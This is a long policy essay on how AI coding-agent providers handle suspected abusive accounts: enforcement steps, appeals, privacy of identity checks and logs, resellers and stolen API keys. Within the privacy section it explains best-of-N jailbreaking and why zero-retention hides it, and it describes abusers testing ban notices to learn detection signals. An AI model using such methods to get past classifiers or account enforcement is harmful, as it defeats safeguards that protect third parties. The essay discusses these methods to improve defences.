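A provider can respond to a suspicious account in at least six ways. In rising order of severity, it can ask a question, require a step-up check (extra proof of identity or purpose), slow the service down, withdraw some capabilities, suspend the account or terminate it. The milder options let a provider act on evidence that is too weak to justify a ban.

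Suppose that p is the probability that an account is abusive, B is the harm that a response prevents if the account is abusive, and C is the cost to the customer if the account is honest. The response does more good than harm when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (B + C)

As an invented example, an identity check might cost an honest developer $5 worth of time and prevent $500 of harm by an abuser. The check is worthwhile if the chance that a flagged customer is an abuser is above about 1%. A ban that costs an honest developer $5,000 in lost work and prevents $10,000 of harm is worthwhile only if that chance is above 33%. With the starting detector's precision of 8.7%, the check would be worthwhile but the ban would not. After the second check, precision is about 81%, so the ban would be worthwhile too.

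A provider can act on weaker evidence when the harm is urgent. If an agent appears to be copying a hospital's patient records and stopping it would prevent $1 million of harm, even a ban that costs an honest customer $5,000 is justified when the chance of real theft is above 0.5%. But a one-hour pause to review the account would prevent nearly the same harm and cost an honest tester perhaps $50. A provider should therefore pause a suspicious account quickly and take more time to decide whether to close it.

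The provider may calculate differently, because it doesn't pay for the hospital's losses or a developer's lost work, but it does lose revenue when it cuts off a customer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the American public. This gives the company a financial reason to be lenient with paying customers, although a scandal or a new law could cost it more.

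### How the older industries use the steps

Cloud providers often ask the customer about a problem before imposing a penalty. When Amazon Web Services gets a report that a customer's server is attacking others, it emails the customer and may block the server or suspend the account if it receives no reply within 24 hours. Its response to an access key leaked onto the public internet is narrower. Amazon leaves the customer's existing servers running but attaches a policy to the affected user that denies certain actions, such as ones a thief would use to run up costs, and tells the customer how to replace the key.

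Payment processors can hold a merchant's money. PayPal's user agreement allows it to hold funds for up to 180 days to cover refunds and disputes when it sees a high level of risk. The hold protects buyers from a fraudulent shop, but an honest shop may be unable to pay its suppliers in the meantime. If the processor terminates the contract, the merchant may also be added to MATCH, Mastercard's database of terminated merchants.

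A coding service may hold its customers' work, though it rarely holds their money. According to Anthropic's guide to appeals, people with banned individual accounts can still sign in to export their data or delete the account. This costs the company almost nothing and spares a wrongly banned customer some of the harm. But access to old conversations could help an intruder who kept stolen material in them, so a provider might reasonably withhold them in a serious case.

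Registrars have fewer options because they control little besides the domain name. Since April 5, 2024, their contract with ICANN has required them to act promptly when they have actionable evidence that someone is using a name for DNS abuse. The contract defines this abuse as:

- malware;
- botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers;
- phishing;
- pharming, which secretly redirects visitors to a fake site;
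- spam, but only when it delivers one of the other four.

The registrar must take whatever action is reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt the abuse. Its choice of action may depend on the cause and severity of the harm and on possible collateral damage. The registrar can therefore treat hacked sites more gently than malicious registrations, as Bunton recommends. ICANN put a similar duty on registries.

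The contract doesn't define "promptly" as a number of hours, and the new duty doesn't include a right of appeal for the registrant. ICANN reported that its investigations in the first six months led to over 2,700 names being suspended and over 350 phishing sites being disabled. Those numbers are small compared with the millions of names on blocklists, though registrars also suspend many names without prompting from ICANN. The requirement for evidence would suit coding services well, because it stops a provider from closing an account merely on the basis of a complaint.

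### Matching the response to the kind of access

The choice of response should depend on the kind of abusive access as well as the severity of the harm, because a response that works well against one kind can work badly against another.

| Response | Account opened to do harm | Compromised account | Reseller | Real customer who turns to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Weak, because the customer can lie | Strong if it reaches the real owner | Useful for learning who the end users are | May be enough to stop minor misuse |
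| Step-up check | Strong against accounts in bulk | Strong, because the thief can't pose as the owner | Identifies the reseller but not its customers | Weak, because the customer will pass |
| Slower service | Limits the scale of abuse | Limits the damage until the owner replies | Makes resale less profitable | Gives investigators time |
| Loss of some capabilities | Leaves the abuser with the rest of the service | Protects the owner's ordinary work | Spares harmless end users | Suits misuse of one particular kind |
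| Suspension | Suitable while the provider looks for linked accounts | Best limited to the stolen key or session | Suitable if the reseller won't remove an abuser | Suitable for serious harm or an ignored warning |
| Termination | Suitable once the evidence is strong | Almost never suitable | Suitable if the reseller hides abuse | Suitable for grave or repeated misuse |

If an account is compromised, the provider has to question the owner outside the session, for example by phoning the billing contact, because the thief will answer any question asked inside it. A step-up check such as a selfie doesn't work either when the thief holds only an API key, because the program using the key can't complete it. The provider has to disable the key and ask the owner to create a new one.

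The provider often doesn't know whether the owner or a thief is using an account. When an old account suddenly attacks a stranger's network, it is reasonable in either case to suspend the account temporarily and then call the owner. Termination is right only if the owner launched the attack, so it should wait until the provider knows who did.

A failed check should not lead straight to a ban. Many failures are innocent, and some people abandon the check because they don't trust the firm that runs it. If they lose only the capability that prompted the check, the mistake is easy to correct. But graduated responses include warnings, which give real abusers a reason to hurry or switch accounts. Warning a group like GTG-1002 would have been a mistake, because Anthropic had good evidence that it was breaking into government systems.

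### What a fair appeal needs

A customer can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is. A ban notice that a Codex user copied into *Codex Account Just Got Banned*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, attributes the ban to recent activity that violated the company's terms and usage policies. The notice includes an appeal button but doesn't name a rule, a date or a project. In another thread, *OpenAI False Ban on June 7, Appeal Denied on June 9*, a user alleges that OpenAI rejected an appeal within two days, again without giving a reason. The user may have broken a rule, but a customer who doesn't know what triggered a ban can only describe their work in general and hope to include the relevant detail.

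Explaining bans in full would help abusers, though. An operator with 5,000 accounts could change one detail at a time, such as the card on some accounts and the browser on others, and read the ban notices to see which change worked. More precise notices would let the operator learn this from fewer accounts. Even *False positives and third-party abuse in ChatGPT/Codex enforcement*, a user's post arguing for better safeguards, accepts that OpenAI can't explain every signal in public.

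The provider can avoid most of this problem by describing the conduct and keeping the method of detection secret. An intruder learns nothing new from "On March 3, your agent tried passwords on a server that does not appear to belong to you," and an honest tester can reply with a contract. "Your browser matches that of a banned account" is much more useful to an abuser, because it reveals a link that the provider can use again. When a ban rests on account linking, the provider could say only that it believes the customer also runs another account, and invite proof to the contrary. An honest customer in a shared office could then send a lease or a payroll record.

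For payment-account contracts made since April 28, 2026, British rules usually require a bank to give 90 days' notice before it closes an account and to explain the decision specifically enough for the customer to understand it. There are exceptions for suspected serious crime, where a warning could let the customer move the money.

An appeal also needs a reviewer who didn't make the original decision and has the power to reverse it. Anthropic's Safeguards team designs the company's detection systems and also investigates appeals. Even if different people do the two jobs, a reviewer may trust a colleague's system too much. The number of appeals also makes careful review difficult. The 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 work out at about 2,200 a day. At 15 minutes each, they would keep nearly 70 people busy for eight hours every day. A company with fewer reviewers has to spend less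 time on each appeal or leave some to software.

Making it harder to appeal in bulk could shorten the queue. From July 8, 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to require an identity check as part of what SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* calls an enhanced appeals process. That should discourage operators with thousands of accounts, which should make honest appeals easier to identify. But it doesn't help people who say an identity check caused their ban, as the Russian users do, and it shuts out anyone without an accepted document.

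Appeals also need to be decided quickly, because a developer who gets the account back after six weeks may already have lost a client. The provider could first decide appeals from customers who pay for business use, but a student with an exam project may have just as much at stake. It could instead give everyone limited access during the appeal, for instance to a weaker model with no network tools, unless there is strong evidence of serious harm.

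Anthropic's appeal form works only for users who are logged in to the banned account. This is sensible because it proves that the applicant can use the account, but it may exclude someone whose account was stolen and who has also lost control of their email. Such a person needs another way to appeal, for example by showing proof of past payments.

When a customer wins an appeal, the provider should restore access and clear any linked accounts it came to suspect because of the mistaken ban. It should also correct the label in the data that trains its detector, so that the next version doesn't learn from the error. If it shared the ban with other companies, it should tell them the ban was a mistake.

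### European law on reasons and appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to making such an appeal compulsory. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. When a hosting service suspends or terminates an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement has to include:

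- what the service has decided and, where relevant, for how long;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision;
- whether the service used automated means;
- the law or the contract term that the user broke;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

The "cyber abuse" and "usage policy" notices that users have published would probably fall short of this if Article 17 applied to them, because they don't give the facts. Under the Act, the statement need only be as precise as is reasonably possible in the circumstances. The Act also exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, which includes much ordinary spam.

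Online platforms, the hosting services that also spread users' content to the public, have further duties under Article 20 unless they are small companies. They must let users file complaints electronically and for free for at least six months after a decision, and they can't use software alone to decide those complaints. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision isn't binding.

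It is uncertain whether any of this covers an agentic coding service. A model that writes code and runs commands does more than store what a customer gave it. But many AI services also keep a customer's files or let the customer publish a finished page, which looks much more like hosting. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Act covers some aspects of Claude.ai, its chat website, but holds that others fall outside it. The report's overview mentions action against accounts and the removal of search results but doesn't list the covered features. This is Anthropic's own reading, and a regulator or court could decide differently.

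Whether the duty to give reasons applies also depends on why the user was banned. Article 17 is about content that a user provides. A prompt asking for malware could count as such content, if the service is a hosting service at all. A ban for opening an account from an unsupported country or sharing a subscription has less to do with content, so the duty may not apply even on a service that the Act otherwise covers.

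The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation has stricter rules on notice but is an even worse fit. Under Article 4, a platform that terminates a business user must normally give a statement of reasons at least 30 days beforehand, though there are exceptions, including for repeated violations. Article 11 requires all but small platforms to handle complaints free of charge. But the regulation protects businesses that offer goods or services to consumers through a platform, such as a shop on an online marketplace, and a developer who rents a coding agent isn't using it to reach consumers. If an AI company ran a store where developers sold add-ons to the public, the regulation could protect those sellers, but only in their dealings with the store. The European Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025.

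## What due diligence costs in privacy

Due diligence reduces customers' privacy because the provider collects identity data, reads their work, and keeps records that it may pass on. A customer who appeals a ban often has to give the provider more information, such as a client's contract, a lease or a passport.

Reading customers' work is a much bigger intrusion at a coding service than at cloud, payment and domain-name companies, which mostly don't see their customers' internal work. One coding session can contain unreleased source code, a database password and the records of hospital patients who have never heard of the AI company and can't object.

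### Who holds the passport photo

Anthropic is the data controller for its identity checks, so it decides how the data may be used and how long to keep it. Persona, the verification firm, holds the images, but Anthropic's staff can open the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic doesn't copy the images to its own systems or train models on them. Persona must delete the images within time limits that Anthropic has set but doesn't state on its help page.

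Anthropic also tells users that it uses this data only to confirm who they are. But its contract also lets Persona use the data to improve its fraud prevention, which is a useful but separate purpose.

A check can also produce a facial geometry template, a numerical description of a face that software can compare with other faces. An Illinois law penalizes companies $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for collecting such data without proper consent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Facebook settled a class action under that law for $650 million.

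In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an intruder had broken into a customer-service contractor's systems and might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor had the photos because it reviewed appeals from users whose age was in doubt. A company can therefore lose control of identity documents even if its own systems stay secure, and handling appeals adds to that risk.

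A victim can change a stolen password in a minute, but needs weeks to replace a passport and can't replace their face. Thieves can also use stolen images of passports and faces to try to pass identity checks elsewhere, so a leak from one company's due diligence can weaken another company's checks. The Next Web reports a separate incident in which about 2,500 Persona files were accessible on a US government-authorised endpoint. It is unclear how sensitive the files were, so the incident is not evidence that Persona leaked identity documents.

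Domain registration shows how public identity records can harm privacy. Until May 2018, anyone could look up the name, address and phone number of many domain owners in a directory called WHOIS. Spammers collected these details, and security investigators used them to link malicious domains. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, registrars hid most of the personal details, which protected honest owners but made the investigators' work harder.

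### What providers keep of the work

How long a provider keeps a customer's work depends on the product, the model and the contract. The table lists terms from Anthropic (for Claude Code, taken from its *Data policies*), OpenAI and Google Cloud, which sells access to its own and other companies' models.

| Service and terms | What the company keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, personal plan, training allowed | Session data | 5 years |
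| Claude Code, personal plan, training refused | Session data | 30 days |
| OpenAI's API, default terms | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses | Normally up to 30 days |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud, online terms | Prompts logged after a classifier detects suspicious activity | Up to 90 days |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud, master agreement | No prompts for abuse review by default | Not applicable |
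| Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and several GPT models on Google Cloud | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

Authorised Google employees may read the flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them. Customers who have signed a separate contract, the Google Cloud Master Agreement, are exempt by default. The exemption depends on the contract, not the risk, so a thief using an exempt customer's key may face less human scrutiny than a student who accepted the online terms.

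Sensitive information is hard to remove from a coding session. When a Claude Code user agrees to share a transcript as feedback, Anthropic removes API keys and tokens that match known patterns, but uploads source code and file contents unchanged. Pattern matching finds keys that start with a standard prefix but misses a real patient's diagnosis in a test file.

### Customers the provider can't watch

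Some businesses have a zero-retention contract, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and responses after answering. Banks and law firms want this because they have promised their own clients confidentiality. The provider must approve each customer, and Anthropic doesn't offer such contracts on personal plans.

Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep content where the law requires it or to combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them.

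These contracts make some attacks very hard to detect. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends many slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each has an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A classifier that judges each request separately may refuse 299 of them and miss the one that succeeds, whereas 300 nearly identical requests would be obvious in a stored log.

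Anthropic has stopped offering ordinary zero retention for its strongest models. Since June 9, 2026, customers of Mythos-class models have had to accept 30 days of data storage on every platform that offers them, under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). Some customers, especially in regulated industries, found the models difficult to use on those terms.

In September, Anthropic announced a replacement and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the replacement was ready. For those customers, Anthropic did without the stored logs it had said it needed to detect the most sophisticated misuse. It presumably judged them to be low-risk, but it had cited theft of business customers' credentials as one of the dangers.

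OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from specific customers and models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read the content that its classifiers flag. The customer gets written notice first, which is fair to an honest company, but the warning also lets anyone misusing the model stop or move elsewhere.

### Disclosure to the authorities

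Anthropic changed its privacy policy for consumer accounts on July 8, 2026, and summaries of the change disagree about the old rules. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024) already let the company disclose data without a legal demand if it decided this was necessary to protect somebody's safety or prevent fraud. Tech Jacks Solutions instead described the earlier policy as requiring formal legal process, such as a subpoena, though it said that confirming this would require the full text.

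ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, sets the January 2026 and July 2026 versions side by side. The main differences are these:

| Subject | January 2026 version | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Test for voluntary disclosure | Anthropic determines that it is necessary | Anthropic believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary |
| Danger | Health and safety of a person | Serious harm to a person or to property |
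| Crime | Fraud or credit risk | Fraud or other illegal activity |
| Government demands | Disclosure as required by law, including in response to requests or to assist investigations | Compliance with law, legal process or an enforceable government request |

The new wording covers break-ins more clearly, because a break-in is illegal but doesn't have to involve fraud. But the old version also allowed disclosure to enforce contracts or as otherwise permitted by law, so the practical change may be small. Meta has a similar clause, which suggests the new wording is fairly standard.

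Anthropic has a stricter rule for government requests. It requires valid legal process unless it believes an emergency could cause imminent physical harm or death, and it normally tells the user about the request. This rule is compatible with the privacy policy because it limits only how Anthropic answers governments, while the policy also covers information Anthropic volunteers.

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 2 government requests for content and provided data for both. It received 20 requests for other account information, such as names and email addresses, and provided data for 7. It received no emergency requests. In the same months, Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child sexual abuse reports. The request counts exclude these reports and anything else the company volunteers, so they don't show how often Anthropic tells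 the police about a suspected hacker.

A policy that allows disclosure can have consequences even if the company discloses nothing. In February 2026, the US Department of Justice argued in court that attorney-client privilege does not protect conversations with Claude. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that the department cited Anthropic's data collection and the possibility that the company could disclose data to the government.

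### People who stay away

Some people will avoid a service that checks their identity and stores their work. A dissident may fear that a record linking their passport to a censorship-evasion tool will reach their government. A journalist who has an agent sort leaked documents puts the source's name in the log, and a security researcher may leave a description of an unfixed flaw there. All three have good reasons to use a VPN and avoid identity checks, but doing so makes them look like abusers.

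The best evidence for this chilling effect comes from other services. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20% after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so many of the people who stopped probably had nothing to hide. Nobody seems to have measured the effect for coding agents. A provider could start by counting how many customers give up at the identity check, though that count would miss people who never signed up.

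### Letting software look first

Providers can limit the loss of privacy by having software review the work and letting people see it only after a flag. Anthropic says none of its staff can read retained conversations from its covered models by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them for specific reasons, such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. This method protects most customers from human readers but can expose the contents of a flagged session.

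Human review of flagged accounts protects honest customers from wrongful bans, but it also intrudes on their privacy. The number of honest customers affected depends on the detector's precision. In the earlier example of a million accounts, if a person reads the work behind every flag, more than ten honest customers lose some privacy for each abuser found.

Two newer systems keep the provider's staff from reading the work at all. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes one that lets the customer store the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software looks for patterns over a rolling period and sends any flags to the customer. The customer has to investigate them, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that this means staffing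 the alert queue. Anthropic's *API and data retention* now lists the system among the company's data arrangements.

OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, gives the provider slightly more information. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company receives the type and severity of a suspected risk but not the prompts or responses. It can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant content. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August, and its developer documentation now includes setup requirements.

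Both designs suit compromised accounts, because the real owner learns about the intruder and can inspect the evidence. They are less useful if the customer is the abuser. Sending a flag to a company that is running the attack only warns it. Anthropic also doesn't explain in its announcement what happens if a customer ignores a flag. OpenAI can act on its signal, but its staff need the customer's help to check whether the signal is right.

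### Summaries of groups of conversations

Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, looks for patterns across many conversations without having an analyst read them. It works in four steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. A model describes each group, and the system drops groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
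4. Another automated check looks for private details that remain.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations in several languages, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic has also used it to find a network of automated accounts that produced spam to manipulate search results, although no single conversation broke the rules. It has also used Clio to identify false positives, such as ordinary programming questions about security that a classifier had mistaken for hacking.

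The minimum group size protects people with unusual conversations, but it can hide a lone intruder, whose work may resemble nobody else's. Lowering the minimum would help investigators but make people easier to identify. To ban anyone, the provider has to trace a group back to accounts, and the summaries are then no longer anonymous. Even a well-disguised summary can reveal a secret if only one company is working on the product it describes.

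Removing a user's name from stored work has the same limitation. Anthropic separates flagged content from the user's ID before using the content to train safety classifiers, but its policy allows the company to reconnect them to enforce its rules.

### Deleting the logs early

Deleting logs sooner limits what a thief or a court can obtain, though it doesn't protect anyone while the logs exist. It also limits what investigators can reconstruct. A 30-day log would cover most of the month in which the French-speaking activist attacked political parties with stolen keys. But if a spy takes one step every ten days, the log never contains more than three or four steps at once.

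Anthropic and OpenAI both keep safety logs for up to 30 days, with exceptions. Anthropic can keep flagged content from its covered models for longer. It separately stores transcripts of local Claude Code sessions for six years by default when they fall under its Compliance API, which lets an organisation review its employees' use. Deleting the safety log after 30 days therefore does little for the privacy of an employee whose session is still in the compliance archive.

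### Proving a fact without a name

An anonymous credential lets someone prove a fact, such as being over 18, without saying who they are. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks the person once and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone. When a service asks, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a validly signed credential and that the fact is true. The service can check the proof without seeing the name, the document number or the signature.

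The same technique can make bans last. The phone can combine a secret in the credential with the coding service's name to produce a pseudonym that is always the same at that service but different and unlinkable at another. A banned customer can't open a second account with the same credential, even though the service never learns their name. This protects customers from tracking across companies, but it also prevents companies from using the pseudonyms for a shared blacklist.

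An anonymous credential still reveals the fact it proves, and the customer's payment card or internet address may reveal much more. The credential doesn't stop a straw buyer from lending out a phone. The provider also has no name to compare with sanctions lists or give to the police unless the issuer can uncover it, and then the customer has to trust the issuer.

Versions of this technology are already in use. Since 2022, Apple devices have been able to prove to websites that they are genuine without identifying their owners, and Google added anonymous proofs of age to its Wallet app in 2025. EU countries are due to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026, though the wallets don't all have to use this kind of proof. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to accept anonymous credentials for identity checks.

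These credentials would work best for simple questions at sign-up. They can't show what an agent is doing, so a provider that adopted them would probably rely even more on monitoring the agent's work.

### Legal tests in Europe and the United States

Under the GDPR, companies often rely on legitimate interests to justify processing personal data for fraud prevention and security. They have to pass three tests: the interest must be lawful and real, the processing must be necessary for it, and the customer's rights must not outweigh it. Necessity is hard to show if a less intrusive method would work about as well. Storing every prompt for 30 days is easier to defend for a model that can help break into a power grid than for one that corrects spelling. The availability of Private Safety Processing could also make it harder to argue that staff need access to everything.

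Stricter rules apply when a company uses facial templates to identify someone. The company usually needs the person's explicit consent, which is valid only if the person can refuse without suffering for it. Anthropic's policy describes verification as the user's choice, but the technology lawyer Tanya Chib, quoted by PPC Land, objects that the policy doesn't say what happens to someone who refuses. Her objection is strong if refusal means losing the account. Anthropic could address it by offering a check without face recognition, such as a short video call with a trained employee.

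Anthropic's policy lists "vital interests", a legal basis usually reserved for matters of life and death, alongside consent in the row that covers identity checks. This is another point PPC Land finds odd, but the same row now includes protecting the safety of the user or another person, which is a more likely reason for the addition than identity checks.

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government but not by private companies, so a company can generally search its own systems for abuse and report what it finds. But if the government requires or strongly encourages the search, a court may treat the company as its agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the amendment even to drug tests that federal rules allowed railways to run but didn't require. American law on child sexual abuse material reduces this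 risk by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look for it. A rule that made coding services monitor customers for the police would be more vulnerable to a Fourth Amendment challenge.

The Stored Communications Act restricts some providers from voluntarily giving the government the content of communications. Exceptions include emergencies and protecting the provider's own rights or property. How far the act covers conversations with an AI model is unsettled.

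The Fourth Amendment may require police to get a warrant before opening material that only a provider's software has reviewed. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched email attachments to known images of child abuse, but no Google employee had looked at the attachments before the police opened them. A federal appeals court ruled that the police needed a warrant because they had seen more than Google had. Other appeals courts have ruled for the police in similar cases. If the reasoning in *Wilson* applies to coding sessions, a provider could still report that its software had flagged a session no employee had read, but the police would need a warrant to read that session.

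## Resold access, stolen keys and the move to other tools

Checks on identity, payment and past conduct apply to the account holder, who often isn't the person using the agent. A company may build a coding tool on an AI model and send all its users' requests through one API key. Developers may connect through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to several AI companies' models, or buy access from a reseller. Someone may also be using a stolen key.

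Some users don't know whose model they are using. Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One of those customers was an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, who revealed working passwords or keys from several Chinese firms. Anthropic could hardly have checked these customers' identities, since they didn't know they were using its service.

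Legal chains of access can also be long. American government bodies can buy Claude through the reseller Carahsoft, and Anthropic's terms for those sales let a buyer use Claude in products for its own customers. A user of such a product is three contracts away from Anthropic.

### How older industries pass duties down the chain

The 2024 US cloud proposal would have required foreign resellers to run their own identification programmes. Kelly and Saade point out that a reseller typically knows its customers' details but can't see what they do, while the cloud provider can see what they do but typically lacks their details. A reseller that preferred monitoring to identity checks would therefore need the provider to do the monitoring, and the provider could also offer to run the identity checks.

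Card payments have a similar arrangement, in which an acquirer can let another firm, called a payment facilitator, sign up small shops. The facilitator vets the shops and pays them their takings, but the acquirer remains responsible to the card network for what the shops do. Card networks have traditionally required a shop to sign a contract directly with the acquirer once its yearly sales pass a certain limit.

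Domain registrars also use resellers. ICANN's contract holds the registrar responsible for every name it manages, including those sold by resellers, and requires a written agreement with each reseller.

These rules are similar as written, but the acquirer has the strongest reason to enforce them because it may have to cover the refunds. An AI company doesn't face that risk, so it may accept a reseller's assurances without checking them. A duty passed to resellers probably needs a penalty, such as a deposit that the reseller forfeits if it ignores reports of abuse.

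### What to ask of a business that builds on a model

Suppose a company sells a coding tool to 50,000 people through one API key, and five of them are attackers. If the AI company can see only the key, it has to tolerate the attackers or cut off 49,995 honest users along with them.

OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes a way to act against one user without cutting off the whole business that serves them. The business labels each request with a safety identifier, which stays the same for each user but doesn't contain a name or email address. OpenAI can then delay that user's answers while it runs more checks, or block the user completely. If violations continue, it may still cut off the whole business. For GPT-5 and later models, it sends a warning email and usually waits seven days before doing so.

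Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that the company's gateway forwards these safety identifiers to whichever of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta handles the request, but only if the developer has set one. OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. The only reason its guide gives for blocking individual users is suspicious work in biology and chemistry, though the same method would suit computer break-ins.

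An identifier shows that two requests came from the same user, but not who the user is. It also depends on the business being honest, since a dishonest one could make identifiers up. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block is awkward to correct. The business could presumably give the customer a new identifier, but a blocked attacker would want one too.

An AI company could reasonably demand more than a label. It could require the business to:

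- send a stable identifier for every user;
- verify users before giving them an agent that can reach outside networks;
- keep records that connect each identifier to a customer, and answer urgent questions within hours;
- block a user on request and look for that user's other accounts;
- get permission before letting anyone resell the service further.

A small start-up could manage the first of these in an afternoon, while verification would cost it money and drive away customers. The payment industry limits that burden by exempting small shops from a direct contract. Volume is a poor threshold for coding agents, though, because a break-in may take only a few hundred requests. Basing the duty on what the agent can do would make more sense. A tool that suggests the next line of code needs less checking than one that runs commands on a server.

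Anthropic already forbids developers from routing their users' requests through personal subscriptions. Customers can share API keys with their own authorised users, but the key's owner must pay for their use and can't resell access. These rules won't stop a determined reseller, but they let Anthropic close the account without proving that one of the reseller's customers attacked somebody.

### A stolen key that worked for three weeks

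In September 2026, Anthropic reported on several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. The affiliates had taken one victim's AI keys from the systems of its software vendors, and an attacker used one of the keys for about three weeks. The attacker used it to break into a French retail chain, probe an online identity platform and continue an attack on a nonprofit organisation. The same activity included work on a shop for stolen payment cards, disguised as a French police website.

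Checking the key owner's identity with a passport, a selfie and a complete list of shareholders would not have helped, because the owner was a genuine customer. The owner may not even have been careless, since the thieves got the key from a supplier.

According to Anthropic, a criminal can sell a stolen key, use it for computing that somebody else pays for, or use it to hide, because the attack appears to come from the key's owner. Thieves therefore search for keys on a large scale. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Other thieves search public code, websites and chatbots.

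Several signals and protections might have shortened the three weeks, but each has a weakness.

| Signal or protection | How it helps | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden change in the work | A key for a shop's chatbot stands out when it starts running attack tools | The contrast is small if the owner's staff do varied technical work |
| The same instructions on unrelated customers' keys | Suggests that one intruder holds all of them | Needs at least two stolen keys |
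| A list of approved network addresses | Makes the key useless elsewhere | Does not stop an intruder inside the owner's own network |
| Expiry after seven days | Limits the theft to a week | An intruder who still has access can take the next key |
| A daily spending limit | Caps the amount of work | A break-in may cost very little |
| Scanning public code for exposed keys | Lets the provider cancel a key before anyone uses it | Misses keys that thieves take from private systems, as in this case |

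A change in the kind of work done with a key looks like the most promising sign of theft, because few companies use the same key for ordinary business and for building a stolen-card shop. The provider could also send the owner, who knows best which work is normal, a short daily summary of where the key was used and for what. Limiting the key to approved network addresses is simpler still, because a program on a company's server usually connects from the same few places.

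Cancelling one key doesn't necessarily stop the intruder. A Russian-speaking group broke into an AI vendor's test system, took the vendor's keys for several AI companies' models, and switched its attacks from its own keys to the stolen ones. An AI company that discovers such a theft should tell the system's owner to replace every key on it, including keys issued by competitors.

### When an account stops paying

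For someone who abuses accounts for money, an account is worth having as long as:

value per day × days until the ban > cost of obtaining the account

Suppose an account costs $50 to obtain and earns its operator $20 a day. The operator breaks even after two and a half days. If the provider bans the account after two days, the operator loses $10. If the account lasts 30 days, the operator makes $600 − $50 = $550.

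The provider could also make the 30-day account unprofitable by adding checks that raise its cost above $600, but honest customers would have to pass the same checks. Faster detection mostly avoids burdening them, provided it doesn't produce many more false positives.

Detecting abusive accounts quickly matters more than eventually catching a large share of them. If the provider has a 10% chance of catching an abusive account on any given day, it will catch about 96% of such accounts within 30 days. But the average account will still survive for ten days and earn its operator $150 after costs. For the average account to lose money, the daily chance of detection has to be above 40%.

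Free credits make a quick ban less effective because the operator gets their value immediately. If the account in the example comes with a $100 credit that the operator can resell on the first day, the operator makes a $90 profit even if the account lasts only two days. Delaying the credit for a week would remove that profit.

Stolen keys can be very cheap. If a thief spends $1,000 on a search that finds 200 working keys, each key costs $5, which the thief recovers in six hours. Protections that leave thieves with fewer usable keys help as much as faster bans. If only 20 of the 200 keys work outside their owners' networks, the cost per usable key rises to $50.

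The calculation does not work for one-off attacks. The Russian-speaking group that stole the AI vendor's keys had earlier taken about 26 gigabytes of data from a single victim and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving $1.5 million is worth $150, three times the price of the account in the example. The attack may also take only a few hours, in which case a ban after two days would not stop it.

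Making accounts unprofitable doesn't deter states either. A spy agency that wants another country's military correspondence won't give up just because it loses $10 on each account, and it can afford better ones. Fast detection is still worthwhile against spies and extortionists because it may interrupt the theft, but it is unlikely to make them stop trying.

### Where abusers go next

Abuse that is no longer profitable at one provider may move to another instead of stopping, which is called displacement. In December 2009, for example, China's domain-name registry began requiring paperwork from people registering .cn names. He Liu and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, compared old registration records with links collected from spam emails. They found that spammers largely abandoned new .cn names and moved to other endings, especially Russia's .ru. The registry did reduce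 abuse of .cn, at least for a time.

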